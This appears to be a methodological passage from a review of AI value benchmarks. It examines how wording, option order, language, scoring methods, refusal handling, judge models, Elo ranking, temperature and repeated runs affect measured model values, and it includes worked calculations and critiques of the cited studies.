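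The figures for option order look too low. A model that answers correctly in every order is also consistent, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would mean that the models got more than half of the factual questions wrong, although these included school science questions. The calculation may have compared the letters chosen instead of the answers they stood for, which would make a model that chose the same answer in every order look inconsistent.

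The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features of a hotel. The estimates varied little between paraphrases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, they varied so much that some were negative, as if the model would pay to avoid a view.

Sensitivity to wording also seems to depend on the type of item. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), five models each rewrote the prompts. The new wordings moderately affected models' ratings on a Schwartz questionnaire but hardly changed their decisions in concrete scenarios. This favours scenarios over abstract statements, though decisions would also be stable if one option in each scenario were clearly better.

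### Do models respond to wording as people do?

People's survey answers also depend on wording, often in predictable ways. If models showed the same effects, benchmark designers could rely on decades of advice about writing questionnaires. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), using questions from Pew surveys. They rewrote each question in a way known to shift people's answers and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models.

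The table shows the average shift in percentage points for three of the models. A positive number means the model shifted in the same direction as people do, and an asterisk marks shifts that could be due to chance.

| Known effect in people | Llama 2 70B, untuned | Llama 2 70B, chat version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to agree with a suggested answer | +7.3 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
| They are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it | −42.2 | +4.0* | +25.3 |
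| They favour options at the top of a list | +5.1 | −0.5* | −2.7* |
| Fewer choose the middle option when they can answer "don't know" | +2.4 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| They move to the mild options when the middle one disappears | +12.2 | +26.5 | +25.0 |

None of the nine models matched people on all five effects. The match in the last row is partly automatic, because answers that can no longer go to the middle option must go to another, and the mild options are next to it.

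The effects also differed widely in size. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for people's tendency to agree, while the nine models ranged from −11.9 to +18.5 points. Tjuatja and colleagues compared only the direction of the effects with earlier research and did not test their rewritten questions on people.

Changes that people mostly ignore also affected models' answers. Scrambling the letters inside words shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the questions from the first row by 28.7 points, five times as much as suggesting an answer in the question did. Models tuned on human feedback were less sensitive than untuned ones to leading questions but more sensitive to typos. The newer results from Kamal and colleagues suggest that ordinary spelling mistakes now matter little, although that study tested milder errors.

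The row about forbidding is hard to interpret because rewording changed the meaning of some questions. One original question asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited for people who don't meet certain requirements. The new version asks whether it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". Someone could believe that voting is a fundamental right and still accept an age limit, so a different answer may not be an effect of wording.

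### Khan's presentation tests and the distance between countries

Khan and colleagues took 180 survey questions with four answer options and changed only how the options appeared. In one test, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another, the model had to write the text of its answer instead of the number. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed their answers significantly. Reversing the scale also reverses the order of the list, so the effect of reversal probably includes position bias.

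To judge the size of the shifts, Khan and colleagues rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and used the differences between 15 countries as a yardstick. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the effect of a change in format was often larger. They calculated the effect as

$$\text{effect} = \lvert w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2 \rvert$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average answers in the two formats and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of the answers that come from each. If each format supplies half of the answers, the effect is only half the difference between the averages. An effect of 0.114 then means that the averages differ by 0.228. One step on a four-point scale is worth 0.333, so this is like moving one step in the same direction on about two-thirds of the questions. The comparison with countries seems to understate how much the format matters.

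Comparing a model's shift between formats with the typical distance between countries helps in judging claims about which country the model resembles. A model whose answers shift by more than that distance may be closest to Germany in one format and to Nigeria in another. But the comparison doesn't show that people are steadier than models, because the people in each country answered in a single format and might have shifted too. It also doesn't show that comparisons between models fail, because the models keep their order if reversing the scale moves them all by the same amount.

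Khan and colleagues also tested a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters so that the two versions of each letter expressed opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then indicated which version they preferred, for 100 pairs per dimension. The table shows how much three changes to this task affected the ratings. Asterisks mark effects with p < 0.01.

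| Dimension | Rating the letters together or separately | Assigned role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The columns are not on a common scale. For two groups of equal size with ratings from 0 to 1, the formula gives at most 0.5, so the 0.770 must come from a wider scale or very unequal groups. The asterisks are a better guide than the sizes of the numbers.

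Khan and colleagues had the models rate the letters as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. This change of role, which they call trivial, may have altered the question. The prompt described the manager's employer as "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a good reason to prefer a letter that looks to the future and accepts uncertainty. Role mattered most on two dimensions, long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance. Changing only the job title would be a cleaner test.

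The test of giving reasons has a different flaw. Its instructions called for an explanation before the rating, but its answer template put the rating first, so some models may have given the rating and then justified it. Even with a better template, reasoning could legitimately change an answer by bringing in something the model had missed. Designers should choose whether to ask for reasons based on how people will use the model, and report that choice.

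### Asking for arguments on both sides

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested in *VAL-Bench* whether models keep the same position when two prompts presuppose opposite views. They used a language model to draw 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections about controversies. In one pair, the model being tested has to explain, in separate answers, why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers and why it believes that they are a necessary part of economic development.

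A second model then judged how far the two answers agree, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). A pair in which the model refuses one prompt gets 0, and a pair in which it refuses both gets 2. The final score rescales the average $\bar s$ to run from 0 to 100:

$$\text{consistency} = 100 \times \frac{\bar s + 2}{4}$$

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3, compared with 24.6 for GPT-4o and 19.5 for the chat version of GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but refusals account for little of the gap between the Claude and GPT models. Without the pairs that contain a refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku would score about 71, Claude Sonnet 4 about 69 and GPT-4o still about 25.

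The judge model also gave scores that were too low at the top of the scale. On test pairs written to agree completely, it gave an average of 81.5, while human annotators gave 99. The high scorers are therefore probably more consistent than their scores suggest.

A low score may not show unstable values. The two prompts ask for different essays, and a model that writes both may be doing what the user asked. Because the prompts say "you believe", a model that complies with both claims two incompatible beliefs. But many users would read such a prompt as a request for the best arguments. Removing "you believe" from half of the prompts would show how much the phrase matters.

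A more direct test for value benchmarks is to keep the question the same and change the view the user expresses. The son could say he is inclined to move his mother to the residence, or to let her stay. If the model recommends whatever he prefers, its answers are weak evidence of how it values freedom or security.

### The language of the prompt

Won and colleagues translated their 18 Korean dilemmas into English and reran them on eight of their models. The share of answers that favoured a given value changed by about 0.20 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.26 across models. Each model switched to the opposite value on two to six dilemmas. With 40 answers per dilemma, two runs of a model that answered at random would differ by only about 0.09, so chance does not explain most of the shift.

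Some comparisons between models gave the same result in both languages. Claude Opus 4.8 had less extreme preferences than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Korean and in English (0.82 against 0.98 on the extremity index in English). Language can also affect whether a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched on, Opus reasoned in 562 of 720 English runs but only 150 of 717 Korean ones.

The order of the models was much less stable in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), which gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed order between English and another language, depending on the language and on whether the models were ranked from left to right or from libertarian to authoritarian. If the rankings in two languages were unrelated,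 five pairs would reverse on average, so the English ranking was almost no guide to the Spanish or French one, although some of the reversals were between models that were nearly tied.

The broad pattern remained when the researchers used independent translations, so poor official translations don't fully explain it. However, some shifts changed in size and occasionally in direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five European languages. That study included only the six of fifteen models that had passed a robustness test. This suggests that some apparent effects of language are ordinary instability, since a model that changes its answer after an English paraphrase will probably also change it after a translation.

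Counting "yes" and "no" across languages can also misrepresent a model's judgment, especially when the question is negative. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") about short moral stories in six languages. It compared the opening "yes" or "no" with the meaning of the whole sentence. Under a fixed rule for reading "yes", the two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

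The models' judgements had barely changed. After negative questions, scores based on whole sentences correlated at 0.94 with those from free answers, but at only 0.67 with scores based on the opening word of the same replies. The meaning of "yes" depends on how the question is phrased as well as on the language. After "Don't you think?" in English, 99% of the usable replies with "yes" or "no" followed the rule that "yes" affirms the positive statement. After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", only 22% did. For questions with a negated adjective, 97% followed the rule in English and 21% in Chinese. A benchmark that counted "yes" could therefore report opposite values for identical judgements.

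Once they had dealt with this, Huang and colleagues found more stability than the other two studies. Judgements by the same model in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. The average change in a story's score between languages was 0.10, half of what Won and colleagues found. The models hardly differ on some of the stories, which describe clear wrongs, and the correlations were lower on the contested stories, at 0.70 and 0.62. But Huang and colleagues averaged over opposite wordings and both orders of the options, which removes some of the instability that a single translation would show.

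A designer who finds that a model's scores differ between languages should compare that difference with the one between two independent translations into the same language. If two Spanish versions of a benchmark give scores as far apart as the Spanish and English versions do, the problem is the wording. If the Spanish versions give similar scores that differ from the English one, an auditor of a system for Spanish speakers needs the Spanish score.

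## Turning answers into scores

After a model answers an item, researchers have to turn its output into a number. They decide what counts as the answer, which value it supports, and how to handle outputs that contain no usable answer. Two teams can report different values for the same model because they made these decisions differently.

Suppose a model receives the item about the 70-year-old woman, with her own flat as option A and the supervised residence as option B. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. For the first token of its answer, this model gives "A" a probability of 0.12 and "B" a probability of 0.18. The other 0.70 goes to words that begin a sentence, such as "I" or "Given". When researchers let the model write 20 answers, it recommends the flat in 13 of them.

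### Three readings of one answer

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three common ways to read a model's choice. The simplest takes the probability of each answer letter as the first token and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. If the letter for freedom has probability 0.12 and the letter for security 0.18, the freedom share is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.18) = 0.40, so the model seems to lean towards security.

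Researchers can instead calculate how probable each complete option is, such as "A. Her own flat". Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole line, which would put long options at a disadvantage. Shen and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of a quantity called perplexity. If both options have five tokens, and the model is certain of the last four once it has written the letter, the freedom share is

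$$\frac{0.12^{1/5}}{0.12^{1/5} + 0.18^{1/5}} = 0.48$$

The remaining method is to let the model write, find the chosen option in the text and count how often each option is chosen. This gives 13/20 = 0.65, so the model leans towards freedom by this measure. Scoring the letters gave the opposite result because it leaves out the 70% of cases that start with a sentence, and in those cases the model mostly recommends the flat.

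Reading answers from token probabilities can go wrong because many models treat "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens, and some give the version with the space more probability. Shen and colleagues found that using the probability of the wrong version could change more than half of a model's answers. Counting written answers avoids this problem but easily misses minority answers. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 10%, five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss that option 81% of the time, partly because the lower temperature cuts its probability to about 4%.

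### Which reading is most stable

Shen and colleagues tested the three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using ten open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and some untuned versions. They used a plain prompt, one that started the model's answer for it ("Certainly! I would select option"), and one that included a solved example about animals. They also reversed the option labels or replaced them with numbers. They drew ten samples per prompt for the written answers.

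The results of all three methods changed considerably when the prompt changed, though less so for larger models. The full-option method's results changed least on average. Letters and written answers were about equally sensitive to the prompt, but in the Llama and Qwen models, written answers changed less than letters when the options were relabelled or reordered.

The advantage of the full-option method comes partly from its formula. Taking a fifth root pulls probabilities together. If a model gives two letters probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the five-token calculation turns them into 0.61 and 0.39. More even distributions differ less from one another, so this method would show smaller shifts even if the model's preferences moved just as much. Shen and colleagues point out that a method giving every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless, and the geometric mean moves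 the probabilities closer to equal. How often the top answer changes is a fairer measure of stability, and by that measure the full-option method was more stable only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

Written answers had a disadvantage too, because ten samples are noisy. Suppose a model picks one of two options 60% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, two sets of ten answers to the same prompt would have different majorities about 39% of the time. Some of the instability in the written answers is therefore sampling error.

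Shen and colleagues also told the models which country to answer for, and checked whether the answers moved towards that country's survey results. In most models, the letter probabilities moved most, while the written answers of Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B changed less. They see this as a weakness of written answers, which may not show a change inside the model. But users only see what the model writes, so a shift in letter probabilities that leaves the text the same hardly matters for an audit, though it does matter for research on how models work.

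### Why researchers once read only the first letter

*Look at the Text* (2024) describes using letter probabilities as a sensible choice for older models, because models without instruction training often continued a question with text that nobody could interpret as an answer. The method suits chat models less well, since they tend to begin with a polite phrase or decline to answer.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared models' most probable answer letters with their written answers on 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" made the mismatch worse. The largest model's most probable letter was then C on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without an example, while its written answers were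 spread more evenly.

Written answers were also more consistent across option orders for five of the six models. Refusals may explain part of this. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, and refusing a question in every order presumably counts as consistent.

Didenko and colleagues note that hosted interfaces to commercial models rarely provide the option probabilities, which rules out the letter and full-option methods. Researchers can still estimate a probability by asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero. Even when available, letter probabilities are of little use for a model that reasons before answering, because its first token is part of the reasoning.

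Simple text matching used to be an unreliable way to identify which option a model chose in a written answer. It was right for only 55% of the answers that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, whereas a small model trained on 1,000 such answers was right 99% of the time. Newer models follow instructions much better. In GYROval, fewer than 2% of answers were neither A nor B, so text matching is generally good enough when the prompt asks for a single letter.

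### From an option to a value

In a two-option benchmark, each option counts for one pole. Surveys need a more complicated key, and its errors can be larger than any difference between reading methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored 106 models on 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They gave each answer a number from 0 to 1 and averaged the numbers, weighted by the model's probability for each answer:

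$$s = \sum_a P(a)\,\phi(a)$$

One question asks how important friends are, and its four answers are scored 1.00, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a weighted average of 0.66. If the researchers had used only its most probable answer, it would have scored 1.00. The weighted average keeps more information, but a model that always gives a middling answer can get the same score as one that alternates between the extremes.

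Zhang and colleagues had five language models vote on which Schwartz values each question measures. All five linked the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign of high confidence. Most readers would probably have expected benevolence. Stimulation and conformity are also at opposite ends of one of Schwartz's two dimensions, so a model that values friendship gets points for both novelty and restraint. The five models may have learned similar associations from similar texts, so their agreement can't replace checking with people which values the question measures.

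### Refusals and unreadable answers

Imagine a benchmark with 100 items about family and 100 about health. A model answers all the family items and picks freedom on 80 of them. It refuses 30 of the health items and picks freedom on 28 of the other 70, or 40%. Its overall freedom share depends on what the researchers do with the 30 refusals:

| Treatment of the refusals | Calculation | Freedom share |
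|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 108/170 | 0.635 |
| Drop them, then average the two themes | (0.80 + 0.40)/2 | 0.600 |
| Count them as half freedom, half security | 123/200 | 0.615 |
| Fill in the most common answer to health items (security) | 108/200 | 0.540 |
| Assume freedom every time | 138/200 | 0.690 |

Dropping the refusals raises the score because health items then make up 41% of the answers instead of half. Averaging each theme separately corrects the imbalance, but it assumes that the model would have answered the refused health items like the others, which is doubtful if it refuses the most sensitive ones.

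Counting refusals as neutral pulls the score towards 0.5. This is reasonable if the model explained both sides and declined to choose, but a blank output gives no information about its values. Replacing refusals with the model's most common answer exaggerates its existing leaning. A second model with a share of 0.62 and no refusals would rank below the first if researchers drop the refusals, and above it if they count them as neutral. The safest approach is to report the number of refusals for each theme and the full range of possible scores, from 0.54 to 0.69.

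Didenko and colleagues excluded unusable answers from GYROval's main analysis and, as a check, replaced them with each item's most common answer. So few answers were unusable that the choice between these methods can hardly matter for most models. It could matter somewhat more for the four models that never gave a usable answer to certain items (about 4% of the benchmark on average), because they have no answers from other runs to fill in for those items.

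Shen and colleagues divided each unreadable answer equally among the options. If 40% of a model's answers to two-option questions are unreadable and 90% of the rest favour freedom, the share counted as favouring freedom is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Poor formatting therefore makes the model look more moderate, much as a position lock does.

Another option is to drop a question for every model if any model refuses it. All models then answer the same questions, but the remaining questions are probably less controversial. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to a European survey, this rule removed the two questions that people most often declined to answer. One asked where they placed themselves between left and right, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

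Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters does not show whether it would refuse to answer. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, but a researcher using only these probabilities would have recorded an answer to each one.

Strict rules for reading answers can also exclude a model from the results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 configurations of open models the same situations in several formats and accepted only answers in exactly the requested form. All of Ministral 3 14B's ratings were valid, but none of its choices between two responses were, while Mistral Nemo gave 4.6% valid ratings and 100% valid choices. These gaps reflect formatting habits. *STONIC* left invalid answers as missing, which seems much better than replacing them with neutral values, and drew a firm conclusion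 only when at least 80% of the answers from each of its four sources were valid.

### When another model reads the answer

A free-text answer has no letter to count, so researchers usually have a second model score it. In ValueBench, GPT-4 Turbo rated from 0 to 10 how far each answer leaned towards "yes". If "yes" counted against the value, Ren and colleagues subtracted the rating from 10. They then averaged the scores for each value. For example, if two ordinary items are rated 8 and 6 and a reversed item is rated 3, the reversed item scores 10 − 3 = 7, and the average is (8 + 6 + 7)/3 = 7.

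The rating turns conditional advice into a single number. When asked whether to mention one's connections to big names, Llama 2 70B recommended it only if the connections were relevant and added to the user's credibility. GPT-4 Turbo rated this answer 8, but another reader might give it a 6 because the condition excludes plain boasting.

Ren and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on 100 pairs of answers to the same question. A sociology student agreed with it about which answer leaned further towards "yes" in 80% of pairs. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The check left out pairs that GPT-4 Turbo had rated equal, which were probably the hardest. It also tested only the order of the two answers, so a judge that rated every answer two points too high would pass, even though its scores for values with no reversed items would all be wrong.

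Chetvergov and colleagues show how much results can depend on the scoring method. They collected short free-text answers to 5,144 situations from Value Portrait, AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice, and scored the answers with five methods. Two methods used the same program to extract passages that express a value. One then passed these to ValueLlama, which judges whether a passage supports or opposes a value, and the other to a DeBERTa classifier, which only detects whether a value is present. Two more applied DeBERTa directly, one to each sentence and the other to the whole answer. The fifth, FULCRA, estimates a positive or negative score for each value.

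| Scorer | Answers with any nonzero score | Answers with several active values | Same leading value as DeBERTa by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama on extracted passages | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| DeBERTa on extracted passages | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | – |
| DeBERTa on the whole answer | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

The choice of scorer can reverse a main finding. Universalism ranked among the top three values when DeBERTa scored extracted passages, but among the bottom two when ValueLlama scored the same passages. Some disagreement is legitimate, because an answer can mention a value in order to criticise it. But ValueLlama also misses values. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers in which ValueLlama detected no value and DeBERTa detected a strong signal, and all eight explicitly stated a value. They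 chose these answers because the scorers disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often ValueLlama misses a value.

An average can also combine how often a value appears in answers with whether those answers support it. ValueLlama detected self-direction in 28% of answers, more than any other value, but those answers often opposed it. It detected universalism in under 5%, and those answers nearly always supported it. Reporting the two measures separately would make such scores much easier to interpret.

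Three people then labelled 200 of the answers, 50 from each source, marking each of the ten Schwartz values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. They agreed moderately on whether a value was present (Fleiss' kappa = 0.415). Chetvergov and colleagues compared three of the scorers with the majority label by calculating the probability that a scorer ranks a value labelled present above one labelled absent, where 0.5 is chance. FULCRA reached 0.893, DeBERTa on extracted passages 0.784 and ValueLlama 0.585.

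FULCRA's lead is less certain than it looks, because its scores were available for only 91 of the 200 answers. However, FULCRA also comes closest to the annotators in the number of values it finds per answer. The kappa and the raw agreement of 73.8% together imply that the annotators marked about a third of the values as present, or three to four per answer. FULCRA finds 3.5 on average, while the other scorers find fewer than one. FULCRA may therefore be good at listing the values in an answer, but it is a poor guide to which is strongest, because its top two scores typically differ by only 0.00024.

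These disagreements barely affect the final ranking of models. Rankings based on the other four scorers correlated at 0.966 to 0.988 with the one based on ValueLlama. These correlations are weak evidence that the scorers are interchangeable, because every ranking also includes the same measure of how well ratings match choices, which involves no scorer. Researchers who use a judge model should therefore check it on individual answers.

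### Ranking values from pairs

When items set many values against each other, researchers often want a single ranking. They can treat each choice as a contest that one value wins and the other loses. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the mathematician Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each value a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

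$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Many researchers then convert them to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses

$$\text{Elo}_i = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i$$

If freedom wins 75% of its contests against security, the odds are 3 to 1 and the strengths differ by ln 3 = 1.10. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives a gap of 191 Elo points. A gap of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of contests. The starting point of 1500 is arbitrary and only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1600 doesn't show that a model holds a value strongly. The limits on comparing forced-choice scores between models still apply.

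Researchers can also calculate Elo ratings one contest at a time, as chess federations do, raising the winner's rating and lowering the loser's after each result. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) warns that the ratings then depend on the order of the contests. That suits chess, where players' strength changes over the years, but the order in which a model answers its dilemmas is arbitrary, so it is better to fit the ratings to all the results at once.

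The Bradley–Terry model is also accurate only if a single scale can describe all the comparisons. If a language model chooses freedom over security 75% of the time and security over tradition 75% of the time, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so it should choose freedom over tradition 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the ratings leave out a real feature of its choices. The method produces a ranking even when it fits the data badly, so researchers should publish the predicted and actual win rates for each pair.

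Scoring also has to account for ties and for the order of the options. A tie is commonly counted as half a win for each side, which treats "it depends" as evidence that the two values are equally strong. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model to capture the preference for a position. A value benchmark could do the same, though showing each pair in both orders is still safer.

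The method also assumes that the contests are independent, as *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) states. Value benchmarks easily violate this assumption. Emma's dilemma about disclosing her health status has six values on one side and three on the other. If researchers count a win for each value on the chosen side over each value on the other, a single decision produces 18 contests.

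This matters most for the uncertainty of the ratings. *SciArena* (2025), another ranking of models, estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of comparisons at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, refits the ratings, and does this 100 times. The spread of the results gives an interval for each rating. A value benchmark should draw whole dilemmas, with all their runs and value pairs, because drawing single contests would treat the 18 results from Emma's dilemma as independent evidence.

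Treating repeated answers to the same dilemma as independent can make the interval much too narrow. If freedom wins 75 of 100 independent contests against security, the 95% interval for the 191-point gap between their scores runs from about 110 to 270. If the 100 contests are instead 20 dilemmas that the model answered the same way five times each, it runs from about 15 to 370. The interval should also be calculated for the gap itself, since two values' separate intervals can overlap even when one value reliably beats the other.

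## Repeating the measurement

Designers often check a benchmark by running it again. What they can learn from this depends on what they keep the same. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three kinds of repetition. For the item about the 70-year-old woman who has fallen twice, they would look like this:

| What changes | Example | Source of error it reveals |
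|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation | Randomness in the model's output and in the provider's computations |
| The form | "Has had two falls" instead of "has fallen twice" | Wording, layout and the order of the options |
| The settings or the model | A higher temperature, or the same prompt six months later | Dependence on technical settings, and updates to the model |

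Psychologists usually wait some weeks before they give people the same questionnaire again, because people remember their answers. Nothing carries over when researchers start a new conversation with a model, so they can repeat the prompt immediately. But some software between the researcher and the model stores replies and returns the stored reply when it receives an identical prompt. The model then looks perfectly consistent, although it generated only one reply. Lin recommends switching off this storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

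Repeating a prompt on the same day can't show whether the model will answer the same way next year. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Lin cites a study that found GPT-4's performance on several tasks differed greatly between March and June 2023. An auditor should therefore record the exact version and the date, and rerun some items from time to time. If the score changes after an update, the measurement may still be reliable, since the model may have changed.

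### Temperature zero

GYROval's main run used temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose a model chooses freedom over security with probability $p$ at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the probability becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If $p$ is 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the probability of choosing freedom rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. At temperature zero, the model chooses freedom on every run, just as a model with a $p$ of 0.99 does. Near-perfect consistency at this setting comes from removing the randomness, so it doesn't show that the model has a firm preference, and even less that the item measures how much the model values freedom.

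Temperature zero can also distort the score. A model with a $p$ of 0.6 on every item has a freedom share of 0.6 at temperature 1 and of 1 at temperature zero. The score can become less precise too. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Miller in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 when the temperature drops to zero, so a designer would need three times as many items to get the same precision. We would get these variances if $p$ varied evenly between 0 and 1 across items, because averaging many runs at temperature 1 recovers each item's $p$, while at temperature zero every item counts as either 0 or 1.

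Temperature seems to matter little in GYROval. Eleven of the twenty models also answered the items at the temperature their makers recommend, and none of their scores changed significantly. This is probably because these models assign nearly all their probability to one option on most items.

Even at temperature zero, a model does not always give the same output. Providers process many requests together, and the size of the batch slightly affects the calculations. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With software that removed the effect of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such small differences are less likely to change a one-letter answer. The median model in GYROval repeated its answer in about 99.5% of runs, and six of the twenty models never changed an answer.

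### Thirty runs of the same item

With such consistency, the second run of an item adds almost no information to the first. Statisticians express this with the design effect, the factor by which they have to divide the number of answers to get the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per item, and $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variance in the answers that lies between items rather than between runs of the same item. In GYROval, the median $\rho$ was 0.985. With 30 runs, the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29, or about 29.6. The file has 225 rows, one of them a duplicate, so each model gives 6,750 answers, which carry about as much information as 228 independent answers.

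A single run would have given 225 answers. The other 6,525 therefore add about as much information as three new items would. Running the benchmark forever wouldn't help either, because the number can't rise above 225/0.985, which is also about 228. More runs are useful only when a model's answers vary:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect with 30 runs | What 6,750 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
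| 1.000 | 30.0 | 225 |
| 0.985 (median in GYROval) | 29.6 | 228 |
| 0.748 (lowest in GYROval) | 22.7 | 297 |
| 0.500 | 15.5 | 435 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 6,750 |

Ignoring the design effect makes the margin of error far too small. For a share of 0.65, the 95% margin of error is ±0.01 if we count 6,750 independent answers and ±0.06 if we count 228. A score on one of GYROval's two axes comes from 112 items, so its margin is about ±0.09.

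Lin calls the error pseudoreplication, and GYROval's comparison of languages shows how much it can change a conclusion. Eleven models answered the same items in English and Russian, which gives 22 comparisons across the two axes. When Didenko and colleagues treated every answer as independent, eleven of the 22 differences were significant even after a strict correction for multiple tests. When they treated each item as one observation, only two differences were significant before the correction, about as many as chance would produce, and none were significant after it.

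The scores changed between languages by more than reruns would explain. Two halves of the runs in one language differed by at most 0.0013, while the average change between languages was 0.029 on the obedient–emancipative axis and 0.036 on the sacred–secular axis. So the Russian text changed some answers to these particular items. A claim about a model's values requires evidence that the text would have a similar effect on a new set of items. The second analysis tests this, and the evidence there is weak.

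A study can also measure the same model twice under different names. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, both from Yandex, gave identical answers to all 214 items they answered. Didenko and colleagues therefore count nineteen distinct models rather than twenty.

A designer with a fixed budget should generally use it for more items, and for showing each item in both orders, rather than for repeated runs. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. A few runs on a sample of items are enough to find out how random a model's answers are. If they are very random, Lin suggests adding runs until the 95% interval for the average is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. This interval covers only the randomness between runs, so it can be very narrow even when the choice of items leaves the result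 very uncertain.

### Single answers and averages

Published figures on consistency at higher temperatures seem to contradict each other. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires at temperature 1. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, happened to appear twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of 139 cases, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.550.

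The same study also included 35 other items that each appear in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. The researchers averaged each model's answers over the 35 items, once for each occurrence, and the two averages had a correlation of 0.915 across the 50 models.

Contreras (2026) found even higher correlations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times at temperature 1. He derived five traits from the answers, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency to refuse and be cautious). Correlations between scores from the first 15 runs and the last 15 ranged from 0.965 to 0.994.

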